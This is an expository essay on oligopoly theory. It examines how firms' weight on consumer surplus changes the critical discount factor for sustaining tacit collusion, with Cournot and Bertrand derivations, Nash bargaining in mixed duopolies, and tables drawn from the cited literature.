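# Social concern among rivals and whether tacit collusion and mutual restraint can last

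## What holds a tacit agreement together, and what does it mean for a firm to care about consumers?

In tacit collusion, rival firms keep prices up or output down without an explicit agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price or produces more. It is a central topic in the theory of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Tacit collusion is one form of mutual restraint, in which rivals each produce less, build less, or develop a technology more slowly than they would choose to alone. Whether the restraint rests on an open agreement or only on shared expectations, every party has a reason to cheat, and the restraint lasts only while something outweighs that reason.

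Most of the theory assumes that firms care only about profit. A smaller literature assumes that some firms also care about consumers' welfare, and studies how those firms behave towards their rivals.

### Why two rivals earn more by producing less

The usual starting point is Cournot competition, named after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to produce, all firms decide at the same time, and the price settles where buyers will take the whole output. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost and face the price 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that produces q₁ against a rival's q₂ earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), and its best choice is q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. When both firms do this, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.

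Neither firm can improve on this alone, but both can earn more if they cut output together. An extra unit of output lowers the price of everything both firms sell, while the firm producing it counts only the loss on its own sales. If one firm cut its output slightly from 1/3, its own profit would barely change, since that profit was already at its maximum, but its rival's profit would rise at a rate of 1/3 per unit cut. If both cut back until total output is 1/2, the monopoly level, the price rises to 1/2 and each firm earns 1/8, or 12.5 percent more than before.

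Buyers lose more from collusion than the firms gain. Consumer surplus (CS) is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay, and with this demand it equals Q²/2. It falls from 2/9 to 1/8, a loss of 7/72, while the two firms together gain only 2/72. The remaining 5/72 is lost because some purchases no longer happen. This is why Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, describes collusion as reducing overall efficiency as well as transferring money from buyers to sellers.

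The trouble for the firms is that restraint invites cheating. If the rival holds its output at 1/4, a firm's best reply is 3/8.

| | Both compete | Both hold back | One firm cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own output | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Rival's output | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Price | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Firm's own profit | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Rival's profit | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 3/32 ≈ 0.094 |
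| Consumer surplus | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 25/128 ≈ 0.195 |

A firm that breaks the agreement while its rival keeps to it does better than if both had kept to it, and the rival does worse than under open competition. If the two firms competed only once, neither would keep to the agreement.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

One response is explicit collusion, in which firms communicate about a joint strategy. Mota (2020) collects several cases in *Essays on Collusion*, including the cartel of air cargo carriers on which the European Commission imposed fines in 2010. In tacit collusion, firms reach a similar outcome by adapting to one another. Dorner gives the example of two firms that independently decide to answer any price cut with a deeper one. Once both know this, neither has much reason to cut. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi,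 Jullien and colleagues (2003) concede that "tacit coordination" might be the better legal term, since it need not involve collusion in the legal sense.

Whether firms have actually agreed matters a great deal in law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts generally look for evidence of an agreement. Dorner quotes the former judge Richard Posner as saying that the law "just forbids [firms'] agreeing or conspiring not to compete". The practical reason, which Stephen Breyer gave in an opinion Dorner also cites, is that no court could easily order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will probably react.

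The difference between tacit and explicit agreements matters less for whether an arrangement will last. A cartel that the law prohibits cannot sue a member for cheating, so an explicit agreement also has to enforce itself. Talking mainly helps firms reach an understanding, a step the standard theory barely covers. Farrell stresses in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* that the theory's findings concern sticking to a common understanding, which it assumes already exists. Ivaldi and colleagues add that firms able to sustain collusion may still compete in every period as if it were the last. What follows therefore tests whether restraint could survive, without forecasting that it will occur.

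### When cheating does not pay

Repetition makes restraint possible. Suppose the two firms meet period after period with no fixed end, and each can see what the other produced. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each firm holds back until someone cheats, then competes forever. Economists trace this use of the strategy to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971).

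Write W^C for a firm's payoff in a period when both cooperate, W^D for its payoff when it deviates and the rival still holds back, and W^N for its payoff when both compete. Let δ, the discount factor, be the worth today of one unit of payoff a period later, a number between 0 and 1. A firm that never cheats collects W^C in every period, and the discounted sum of that stream is

W^C + δW^C + δ²W^C + … = W^C/(1 − δ).

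A firm that cheats now collects W^D once and W^N ever after, which is worth

W^D + δW^N/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives W^C ≥ (1 − δ)W^D + δW^N, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (W^D − W^C)/(W^D − W^N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, δ*. It is the lowest δ at which no rival gains by cheating, so restraint is harder to sustain when δ* is higher. The formula does not depend on Cournot competition. *Sustainability of collusion and market transparency in a sequential search market* (De Tullio and Puleio, 2021) applies the same expression to a market in which some buyers must pay to find out each seller's price.

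The condition compares the temptation, W^D − W^C, with the punishment loss, W^C − W^N. The temptation is what a firm gains in the one period before its rival reacts. The punishment loss is the gain from the agreement that the firm gives up in every later period. δ* is the temptation divided by the sum of the two, so it depends only on their ratio. Doubling the size of the market doubles both and leaves δ* unchanged.

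In the example, the temptation is 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64 and the punishment loss is 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72. The temptation is slightly larger, and δ* is 9/17, or about 0.53, the same figure students derive in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* (2022). If the firms competed on price instead of quantity, the threshold would be 1/2. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that the two cases are hard to rank in general because a firm that cheats under quantity competition gains less, but retaliation also hurts it less, since it can adjust its own output in response.

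A threshold of 0.53 is easy to meet if only the interest rate R matters. The discount factor δ is then 1/(1 + R), which is at least 9/17 for any rate up to about 89 percent per period. A period in this model is the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond to it. At 10 percent interest a year, that delay would have to exceed six and a half years before restraint collapsed, so ordinary impatience is seldom the obstacle. The chance that the game ends is a more serious obstacle, because firms give less weight to profits they may never receive. If the market has an even chance of disappearing after each period, δ cannot exceed one half and full restraint fails, however patient the owners are. A last period that everyone can foresee is worse still, because nobody can punish cheating in it. Both firms will therefore cheat in that period, which removes the reason for restraint in the period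 before, and so on back to the start.

Firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation is effective only if it costs the cheat enough and is in the other firms' interest when the time comes. The grim trigger easily meets the second condition, because competing is each firm's best reply to a rival that competes.

Firms can also punish cheating more harshly than this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels, works through a "carrot and stick" alternative in which the firms answer cheating by flooding the market for one period, driving the price to zero, and then return to restraint. A firm that doesn't do its part in the flooding only prolongs it. With two firms and no costs, this lowers the threshold from 9/17 to 1/8, but it requires a much more elaborate understanding, which firms that never speak may struggle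 to reach. So 9/17 is best treated as a benchmark for one simple and credible punishment, useful mainly for comparison. Ivaldi and colleagues also use such thresholds to compare markets, treating a feature as making collusion easier if it lowers δ* and harder if it raises it. Adding rivals raises δ*. In the same Cournot market, it is 4/7, or about 0.57, with three firms and about 0.75 with ten.

Firms too impatient to sustain the monopoly output can still collude partially by restricting output less, which leaves each firm less to gain by cheating. Partial collusion is the strongest restraint that holds when full joint maximization cannot. At δ = 0.3, well below the threshold of 0.53, a grim trigger still supports an output of about 0.287 each, a little over halfway from the competitive 1/3 to the collusive 1/4.

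### A firm that cares about consumers

Nothing in the derivation required the payoffs to be profits. Economists who study corporate social responsibility often replace profit with

W = profit + θ·CS,

where θ is the firm's social concern, the weight it puts on consumer surplus in addition to its own profit. At θ = 0 the firm is a pure profit-maximizer. At θ = 0.2 it would give up as much as 20 cents of profit to make consumers a dollar better off. Mota lets θ run from 0 to 1 and takes it as given from outside. (Other models treat responsibility as a quality of the product, for which some customers will pay extra. Those firms may still want only profit.)

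Mota's survey of the literature gives several reasons why a firm might have such an objective. Customers, employees and governments press for it, and a firm may give in to avoid bad publicity. The people in charge may believe in it, as founders sometimes do, and accept lower profits as a result. A good reputation may also discourage regulators from intervening. These motives are hard to observe. Mota cites a 2017 KPMG survey in which more than three quarters of the world's 250 largest firms included some "non-financial" information in their annual reports, but such reporting is weak evidence of a positive θ.

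A less intuitive reason for a firm to care about consumers is purely strategic. In *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017) assume that owners want only profit, in the same market with price 1 − Q and no costs. Before production begins, each firm publicly commits to a weight θ on consumer surplus, for example through its charter or by hiring a manager known to have social concerns. A manager who values consumer surplus will produce more. The rival expects this and does best to produce less, so the committed firm gains market share. But both firms have the same incentive. With two firms, each chooses a θ of about 0.22 and earns a profit of about 0.086 instead of 0.111, which Planer-Friedrich and Sahm liken to a prisoner's dilemma. They give the example of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the least developed countries and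 rewarded it for sales volume rather than profit. Its prices there fell, and other drug companies followed. This kind of concern is a business strategy, and it influences the rival only as long as the owners cannot quietly overrule the manager.

CS in this objective is the surplus of every consumer in the market, including those who buy from the rival. With equal market shares, a firm that counted only its own customers' surplus would count half as much. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2018), in *Why Firms Should Care for All Consumers*, found that firms free to choose between the two measures prefer the wider one, though it may seem the less natural choice for a business. Under the wider measure, a socially concerned firm also has a stake in its rival's output. When the rival produces more, the firm loses profit but values the gain to buyers.

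When θ is above zero, the payoffs from cooperating, cheating and competing in the condition for δ* all change, as do the outputs behind them. Cooperating now means choosing the outputs that maximize the sum of the two firms' W, which may differ from the monopoly output. The model can be used to determine whether firms that care about consumers collude less easily than firms that care only about profit. It is harder to determine whether the result also applies to AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, when they value what AI can do for its users but want to slow down together for the sake of safety.

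## Why does caring about consumers make collusion harder to sustain, and by how much?

In all the published models, the critical discount factor δ* rises when two rivals both put some weight on consumer surplus, so they need more patience to sustain collusion than pure profit-maximizers do. The size of the rise depends on how the firms compete. In a Cournot market with price 1 − Q and no costs, δ* rises only from about 0.53 to at most 0.57. If the firms compete on price, δ* can approach 1, where no firm is patient enough to collude.

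The calculations below work through an example of two firms with the same social concern θ. Published models with more general assumptions serve as a check on the results.

### Two equally concerned firms

Firm 1's payoff is q₁(1 − Q) + θQ²/2. If it produces one more unit, it earns the price, loses some revenue on the units it already sells because the price drops, and values the gain to buyers at θQ. At its best output these effects cancel:

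1 − 2q₁ − q₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂) = 0.

When both firms behave this way, each produces 1/(3 − 2θ), and each has the payoff

W^N = 1/(3 − 2θ)².

At θ = 0 these are the familiar 1/3 and 1/9. At θ = 0.5 each firm produces 1/2 and the price falls to zero. Buyers then get all they want for free, so the example only covers values of θ up to 0.5.

Firms that cooperate choose Q to maximize the sum of their payoffs, Q(1 − Q) + θQ². Consumer surplus counts twice in this sum because both firms value the surplus of the same buyers. The best total output is 1/(2(1 − θ)), and each firm's payoff is

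W^C = 1/(8(1 − θ)).

Now suppose one firm cheats while its rival keeps to its half, 1/(4(1 − θ)). The cheat's best reply is 3/(4(2 − θ)), which gives it

W^D = 9/(32(2 − θ)) + θ/(32(1 − θ)²).

Putting the three payoffs into the condition for a grim trigger and simplifying gives

δ*(θ) = (3 − 2θ)²/(17 − 24θ + 8θ²).

| θ | Output per firm, competing | Output per firm, colluding | Temptation | Punishment loss | δ* | Gain from colluding, % of W^N |
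|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.0156 | 0.0139 | 0.529 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.313 | 0.0098 | 0.0083 | 0.540 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.417 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 | 0.558 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.571 | 0 |

As θ approaches 0.5, δ* approaches 4/7 (0.571) but never reaches it, because at θ = 0.5 competing and colluding are the same thing. The threshold for three firms that care only about profit is also 4/7, so social concern near its upper limit makes collusion harder by about as much as adding one competitor would. The highest interest rate at which restraint survives drops from 89 to 75 percent per period, and few firms discount the future that heavily.

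Cunha and Mota (2020), in *Coordinated Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, analyze a more general version of this market. Each firm's cost of producing q is q²/2, so every additional unit costs more than the last, and the two goods need not be identical. Mota gives the same model in full as a thesis chapter. For identical goods its formula reduces to

δ*(θ) = 4(2 − θ)²/(31 − 33θ + 8θ²),

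which is 16/31, or about 0.516, at θ = 0 and 6/11, or about 0.545, at θ = 0.5. The thresholds are slightly lower than in the market without costs and the rise is smaller, 0.029 instead of 0.042, but the direction is the same. According to a footnote in the chapter, the results also hold when each unit costs the same to make. A constant unit cost only rescales the market, so for identical goods that case has exactly the δ*(θ) in the table.

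Mota found only two earlier papers on how social responsibility affects collusion, one by Tzavara from 2008 and one by Lambertini and Tampieri. Both concern two firms that sell identical goods and choose quantities, and both conclude that responsibility makes collusion harder. In Tzavara's model, however, responsibility means conduct that costs the firms something and raises the price consumers will pay. Consumer surplus isn't part of the firms' objective, so Tzavara's result can't confirm the mechanism in the formulas above.

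That mechanism may not require altruism. Mota notes that a weight on consumer surplus resembles an extra weight on output, which managers who like running a large firm might also have. The model doesn't distinguish between these motives and predicts the same difficulty in colluding for both.

### Why the threshold rises

It is natural to suppose that a firm that cares about consumers is more tempted to cheat, because cheating lowers the price. In the table the temptation gets smaller as θ rises. Written out, the two sides of the comparison are

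temptation = (1 − 2θ)²/(32(2 − θ)(1 − θ)²)

punishment loss = (1 − 2θ)²/(8(1 − θ)(3 − 2θ)²).

The temptation to deviate and the loss from punishment both shrink towards zero as θ approaches 0.5, mainly because the outputs under competition and collusion converge. The punishment loss shrinks slightly faster, falling from 8/9 of the temptation at θ = 0 to 3/4 near θ = 0.5. Since δ* depends only on this ratio, δ* rises as the ratio falls.

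The loss shrinks faster because buyers gain more when the agreement collapses than when one firm cheats. Only the cheating firm expands its output at first, but both firms do after a collapse. Among pure profit-maximizers, for instance, buyers gain about 0.07 when one firm cheats and 0.10 when both compete. A firm with social concern gives some weight to these gains, so the larger gain after a collapse weakens the punishment for cheating.

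Cunha and Mota explain this differently. They write that social responsibility widens both the gap between cheating and colluding (the temptation) and the gap between colluding and competing (the punishment loss), and that it widens the first more. But under their formulas, both gaps shrink when goods are identical and concern is moderate. As θ goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.4, the temptation falls from 0.00667 to 0.00364 to 0.00067, and the punishment loss falls from 0.00625 to 0.00331 to 0.00057. Their proposition that δ* rises is still correct, since it rests on the derivative of the formula. Both gaps widen with θ, as their explanation requires, only when concern is strong enough that an agreement would raise output, or when the goods are complements, which people use together.

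Caring firms are more tempted to cheat if the terms of the agreement stay fixed. Suppose two firms with θ = 0.1 try to keep to an output of 1/4 each, as profit-maximizers would. The temptation is then 0.024 instead of 0.016, the punishment loss is 0.010 instead of 0.014, and δ* rises to 0.70. At θ = 0.2, δ* is 0.94. When θ is above about 0.22, both firms would rather compete than keep to such a low output, so no amount of patience can sustain the agreement.

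Firms with θ = 0.1 that set their own target would choose about 0.278 each, and their δ* would be only 0.534. So the effect in the table is small only because the firms can choose a level of restraint that suits their values. If they inherit a target chosen only for profit, even mild concern for consumers can undo the agreement.

### Less reason to collude at all

A low δ* means that an agreement could last, but firms may still have little reason to want one. Two pure profit-maximizers each gain 12.5 percent of their competitive payoff by colluding, while two firms with θ = 0.4 each gain less than 1 percent.

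At θ = 0.4, collusion raises each firm's profit from 0.041 to 0.069, or by about two thirds. But it also costs consumers 0.066, which each firm counts as a loss of 0.026, nearly as much as its extra profit of 0.028. Each firm would therefore give up at most 0.0017 of profit per period to have the agreement, compared with 0.0139 at θ = 0. Almost any fixed cost of colluding, such as lawyers' fees or a small risk of a fine, would outweigh that gain.

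Social concern removes the motive for a cartel only if the people who decide whether to collude share that concern. The owners in Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model adopt a social objective only for strategic reasons, so they would count the 0.028 gain and ignore the consumers' loss. That gain is about twice what owners of ordinary firms get from colluding, so these owners may have a stronger motive to overrule their managers and collude.

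*Should partially cooperating firms care for consumers?* (Ohnishi, 2026) models two firms that already cooperate, in that each counts part of the other's profit as its own. The firms first decide whether to add consumer surplus to their objectives, then how much weight to give it, and finally how much to produce. The model can show whether cooperating firms would want to take on a social objective, but it has no bearing on δ*, because the cooperation is built into the firms' objectives and doesn't rest on the threat of punishment.

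### Partial collusion, harsher punishments and price wars

A grim trigger that supports full joint maximization is only one kind of agreement. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms Ability to Collude*, consider others, in a working paper on two firms whose production pollutes. They look at collusion that rests on a grim trigger and at collusion that rests on optimal punishments, the harshest ones that firms would be willing to carry out. They find that a weight on consumer surplus has a "pro-competitive effect" under both full and partial collusion. A version of the paper appeared as a book chapter, Lambertini and Tampieri (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms' Ability to Collude*, with the same finding on consumers. (A weight on pollution works differently.)

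Partial collusion follows the same pattern in the market with no costs. At δ = 0.3, two firms with θ = 0.4 can cut output by about 51 percent of the gap between the competitive and collusive levels, compared with 55 percent for profit-maximizers. The gap is also less than half as large for the firms with θ = 0.4, so buyers would hardly notice the restriction.

With harsher punishments the effect of concern is larger. Under the "carrot and stick" strategy, with its one-period flood, δ* is only 1/8 for pure profit-maximizers. A firm that cares about consumers suffers less from the flood, because buyers get everything they want for free and the firm values their surplus of 1/2 at θ/2. Its threshold is

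δ*(θ) = 1/(4(2 − θ)(1 − θ)),

which more than doubles between θ = 0 and θ = 0.4. Collusion remains much easier than under a grim trigger, but the advantage of the harsher punishment shrinks.

A price war has the same weakness as a punishment. Suppose the two firms sell identical goods and set prices, and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Competition then drives the price to zero, and each firm is left with a payoff of θ/2, all of it from its regard for consumers. Under an agreement they would charge the price that maximizes their joint payoff. A cheat needs to charge only slightly less to take the whole market, so its gain is the rival's half of the industry's profit. The threshold becomes

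δ*(θ) = 1/(1 + (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)).

| θ | δ*, quantities with grim trigger | δ*, quantities with one-period flood | δ*, prices with grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.174 | 0.676 |
| 0.4 | 0.558 | 0.260 | 0.893 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 0.571 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

As θ rises from 0 to 0.4, the temptation to cheat under price competition falls from 0.125 to 0.069, but the punishment loss falls much further, from 0.125 to 0.008. A firm that undercuts still takes a large profit from its rival, and the price war that follows hardly hurts it because it values consumers' gain from paying nothing. Agreeing on a smaller mark-up helps only a little, since at θ = 0.4 even the slightest price above cost can be sustained only if δ exceeds 0.83.

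These figures come from an extreme case, because few real sellers can win every customer with a tiny price cut. No comparable figures appear in the work of Tzavara, of Lambertini and Tampieri, or of Cunha and Mota, whose firms all choose quantities. Still, the figures suggest that the small effect in the Cournot model may not be general. The effect is largest where cheating takes business from a rival without benefiting buyers much, and where punishment benefits buyers a great deal.

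### When an agreement means producing more

When two caring firms cooperate, they may cut output or raise it, depending on the weight θ they put on consumer surplus. With identical goods and both firms producing q, one more unit from the rival lowers the price by one unit and costs the firm q in revenue. It also raises consumer surplus by 2q, which the firm values at 2θq. These effects balance at θ = 0.5. An agreement cuts output when θ is below 0.5, because each firm would like the other to produce less, and raises output when θ is above 0.5, because each would like the other to produce more.

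Cunha and Mota generalize this to goods that are not identical. Their parameter γ measures how closely one good substitutes for the other. It is 1 for identical goods, 0 for goods with separate markets and negative for complements. The level of concern at which cooperating and competing lead to the same output is

θ = γ/(1 + γ).

For γ = 0.5 the threshold is 1/3. For complements it is negative, so even firms that care only about profit would agree to produce more, since each firm's sales raise demand for the other's product. Above the threshold, "collusion" makes consumers better off than competition does. Mota advises competition authorities to take this into account when they investigate socially responsible firms.

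That advice needs some qualification. With identical goods, an agreement can raise output only when θ lies between 0.5 and 0.625. The range is narrow because Cunha and Mota require firms to earn positive profits, which rules out higher values. The extra output in this range is also wasteful. When two firms each have θ = 0.5, their joint objective gives consumers' surplus and the firms' profits equal weight, so cooperation maximizes the total. When θ is higher, the pair values consumers' gains more than its own losses and produces units that cost more to make than buyers will pay.

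At θ = 0.6, for example, cooperation raises total output from 0.714 to 0.769 and consumer surplus from 0.255 to 0.296. Each firm's profit falls from 0.038 to 0.015, and the firms' combined loss is larger than the consumers' gain. (Mota's chapter compares only consumer surplus, on the ground that many competition authorities have a mandate to protect consumers.)

Cooperation can raise total welfare more when goods are differentiated. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, each firm produces 0.364 when competing and 0.400, the efficient amount, when cooperating. Consumer surplus rises by about a fifth, and consumers gain slightly more than firms lose in profit.

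Above the threshold, firms also cheat differently. The agreement requires each firm to produce more than is best for it individually, so a firm cheats by producing less and leaving its rival to bear the cost of serving consumers. δ* then measures how hard it is to sustain this higher joint output. It keeps rising with θ, so an agreement that benefits consumers can also be hard to maintain.

### How product differentiation changes the threshold

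For goods that need not be identical, the full formula in Cunha and Mota is

δ*(γ, θ) = [γ(θ − 1) + θ − 3]² / [γ²(θ − 1)² + 4γ(θ − 3)(θ − 1) + 3(θ − 3)(θ − 2)].

It gives the following thresholds.

| Relation between the goods | θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 0.510 | 0.540 | 0.574 |
| Independent (γ = 0) | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.556 |
| Partial substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.548 |
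| Identical (γ = 1) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.545 |

Concern for consumers raises δ* in every row, by 0.03 to 0.07, with the largest increase for complements. The chapter proves that the increase occurs for every γ between −1 and 1 and every θ between 0 and 1, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on how similar the products are.

Greater similarity between the firms' goods raises δ* when θ is below γ/(1 + γ) and lowers it when θ is above. Without social concern, firms that sell closer substitutes therefore find collusion harder, and Mota cites earlier models by Deneckere and by Ross with the same result for quantity competition. At θ = 0.5 the effect reverses, and δ* is lowest for identical goods.

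For any given θ up to 0.5, collusion looks easiest to sustain where cooperating and competing lead to the same output. Independent goods at θ = 0 have the lowest threshold in the table, δ* = 0.500, but two profit-maximizing firms with separate markets have nothing to gain from colluding. Firms selling identical goods at θ = 0.5 have nothing to gain either. A regulator who looked only at δ* would therefore be misled about where firms have a reason to form cartels.

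## What happens when only one rival cares about consumers?

Two firms with the same objective have an obvious agreement available, in which each produces half of the output that is best for the pair. Firms with different objectives disagree about what total output should be. In the market with price 1 − Q and no costs, a profit-maximizer would like total output to be 1/2, while a firm with θ = 0.4 would produce 0.625 if it had the market to itself. The two firms may also disagree about which of them should cut output.

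Because their payoffs differ, each firm has its own critical discount factor. An agreement lasts only if both firms are willing to keep it, so the discount factor δ must exceed the higher of the two thresholds. If one firm would keep the agreement at any δ above 0.4 and the other only at a δ above 0.7, the agreement lasts only if δ is above 0.7. The more willing firm can lower this threshold only by offering its rival better terms.

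### Nash bargaining

To find δ* in such a market, economists need a rule for predicting which agreement the firms would settle on. Several models use Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each firm first works out what it would get without an agreement, which here is its competitive payoff. The firms then choose the outputs that maximize the product of their gains,

(π − π^N) × (W − W^N),

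where π is the profit-maximizer's profit, W is the caring firm's payoff and N marks the competitive level. Both firms have to gain, since the product is zero if either gain is zero. Two people who divided ten dollars by this rule would take five each, because 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4 or any other split. The rule also copes with payoffs in different units. Doubling the scale of one firm's payoff doubles every possible product and leaves the best choice where it was. That helps when one firm counts only profit and the other counts a mixture of profit and consumer surplus.

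The rule is an idealization for tacit collusion, because firms that never communicate would have to find by trial and error the outputs that negotiators would have agreed on.

Mota considers two retailers that buy from one supplier. A supplier with a constant unit cost charges the same price whether the retailers collude or compete, so their game is a rescaled version of the market with no costs. One retailer maximizes profit, and the other profit plus θ times consumer surplus. Moving a unit of output from one to the other then works like handing over money, and bargaining splits the total gain equally.

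At θ = 0.4, each firm gains 0.0083 per period from the agreement. The profit-maximizer needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.572 to keep to it, while the caring firm needs only 0.503. The caring firm is more reliable because it sells more, 0.461 units against 0.164. When a firm exceeds its quota, the price drops on everything it sells, so a larger seller loses more. Starting from the agreed outputs, a small increase in output is worth 0.211 per unit to the profit-maximizer and 0.164 to the caring firm, even though the caring firm also counts the benefit to buyers.

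As the caring firm's concern for consumers (θ) rises from 0 to 1, its threshold for sustaining collusion falls from 0.529 to 0.439, while the profit-maximizer's rises from 0.529 to 0.654. One-sided concern therefore makes collusion harder by raising the profit-maximizer's threshold. At θ = 0.4, that threshold is slightly higher than the 0.558 for two equally concerned firms.

### When costs rise with output

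The picture changes if each additional unit costs more to make than the last. Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2020), in *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion*, study a mixed duopoly, a market in which one of two firms pursues a social objective while the other maximizes profit. Their caring firm is state-owned, as some members of real cartels have been. Both firms sell the same good at the price 1 − Q, and producing q costs either of them q²/2. The caring firm maximizes

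μ·CS + (1 − μ)·profit.

This is the same as a social concern of θ = μ/(1 − μ), so μ = 0.5 means that the firm values a dollar for consumers as much as a dollar of its own profit. The model covers values of μ below 2/3, because above that the caring firm would drive its rival out of the market.

Nash bargaining has no simple formula in this case, so the researchers solved most of it numerically. Mota reports the following values in her thesis.

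| μ | Outputs when competing (caring, other) | Outputs when colluding (caring, other) | Caring firm's threshold | Profit-maximizer's threshold | δ* | Binding firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.516 | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.300, 0.233 | 0.257, 0.188 | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.528 | Profit-maximizer |
| 0.4 | 0.400, 0.200 | 0.339, 0.301 | 0.697 | 0.762 | 0.762 | Profit-maximizer |
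| 0.5 | 0.500, 0.167 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.667 | Caring firm |

Collusion is easiest to sustain at μ = 0, where both firms maximize profit. At μ = 0.2, both firms still cut output, as in an ordinary cartel, and δ* has barely changed.

When μ reaches about 0.388, the agreement changes abruptly. The caring firm still cuts its output, but the profit-maximizer now produces more than it would under competition. At μ = 0.5, for example, the caring firm makes 1/2 and its rival 1/6 without an agreement. The caring firm's last unit costs 1/2 to make and sells for 1/3, while its rival could make another unit for 1/6. Under the agreement each makes 1/3. Total output, the price and consumer surplus stay the same, but the industry's costs fall by a fifth and each firm's profit rises by a third, from 1/24 to 1/18.

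The switch is sudden because consumer surplus grows with the square of total output. A firm that values consumer surplus gets little from a moderate increase in its rival's output. It prefers its rival to produce either very little, which keeps the price high, or a great deal, which benefits consumers. Once μ passes 0.388, the best bargain jumps from one kind of agreement to the other.

The firms also cheat differently. At μ = 0.5 the caring firm would cheat by raising its output back to 1/2, because it wants buyers to have more than the agreement allows. The profit-maximizer would cheat by cutting its output from 1/3 to 2/9, because its last unit under the agreement costs as much to make as it sells for and lowers the price of all its other units. It accepts such a large quota only because the caring firm produces less in return. If it could cut its own output while the caring firm kept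 to the agreement, the price would rise from 1/3 to 4/9 and its profit from 0.056 to 0.074.

This also explains the peak in δ* at μ = 0.4. The profit-maximizer earns 0.0600 under competition, 0.0631 under the agreement and 0.0729 if it cheats, so its gain from cheating is about three times its loss from punishment. With a higher μ, the caring firm competes harder after a breakdown, which makes punishment worse for its rival and lowers the rival's threshold. But the caring firm's own threshold rises, reaching 0.77 at μ = 0.63, because it wants increasingly more output than its partner will agree to.

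Consumers gain from the agreement when μ is between 0.388 and 0.5. At μ = 0.4, total output rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and consumer surplus from 0.180 to 0.205, while the caring firm's profit falls from 0.080 to 0.065. The caring firm's overall payoff improves by less than 1 percent, so it has little reason to want the agreement, and the agreement that helps consumers most is therefore fragile. Above μ = 0.5 consumers lose again, although the sum of consumer surplus and both firms' profits is still higher than under competition.

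Mota and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should be careful with cartels that include a state-owned firm. Their case for leniency depends on rising costs. In the retail model with constant costs, the firms have no waste to eliminate, and collusion lowers total output at every level of social concern. An authority would need to know how a firm's costs change with output as well as what the firm cares about.

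### Letting the caring firm set the terms

Two other models give a state-owned firm more control over the agreement. In Wen and Sasaki (2001), the state-owned firm maximizes total welfare and its partner maximizes profit. According to Mota's summary, the state-owned firm can hold more production capacity than it needs so that it can threaten to flood the market if its partner breaks the agreement. The threat supports an agreement that raises welfare, but the spare capacity costs money.

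Haraguchi and Matsumura (2018) let the state-owned firm propose an agreement, which the private firm can accept or reject. They compare markets in which firms choose quantities with markets in which they choose prices. According to Mota's summary, welfare is higher with collusion under quantity competition when δ is large enough, and with price competition when δ is small. Both papers assume that a public firm pursues the public's welfare. If its managers only want to run a large firm, the agreements they find attractive may not benefit anyone else.

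### Equal quotas for unequal firms

Cunha and Mota also consider one concerned firm and one profit-maximizer, but their firms produce equal amounts, chosen to maximize the sum of the two payoffs, instead of bargaining. For identical goods and θ = 0.25, which corresponds to μ = 0.2 in the mixed duopoly, bargaining produced an agreement with a δ* of 0.528. Under equal quotas, the concerned firm would have to cut its output from 0.300 to 0.222, and its payoff would fall from 0.131 to 0.123. It would rather compete, so no amount of patience can sustain the agreement.

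With partial substitutes (γ = 0.5), more concern first hurts collusion and later helps it. The following values come from working through their model.

| θ of the concerned firm | δ* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 |
| About 0.09 to 0.60 | No agreement possible |
| Just above 0.60 | Close to 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Above about 0.82 | No agreement possible |

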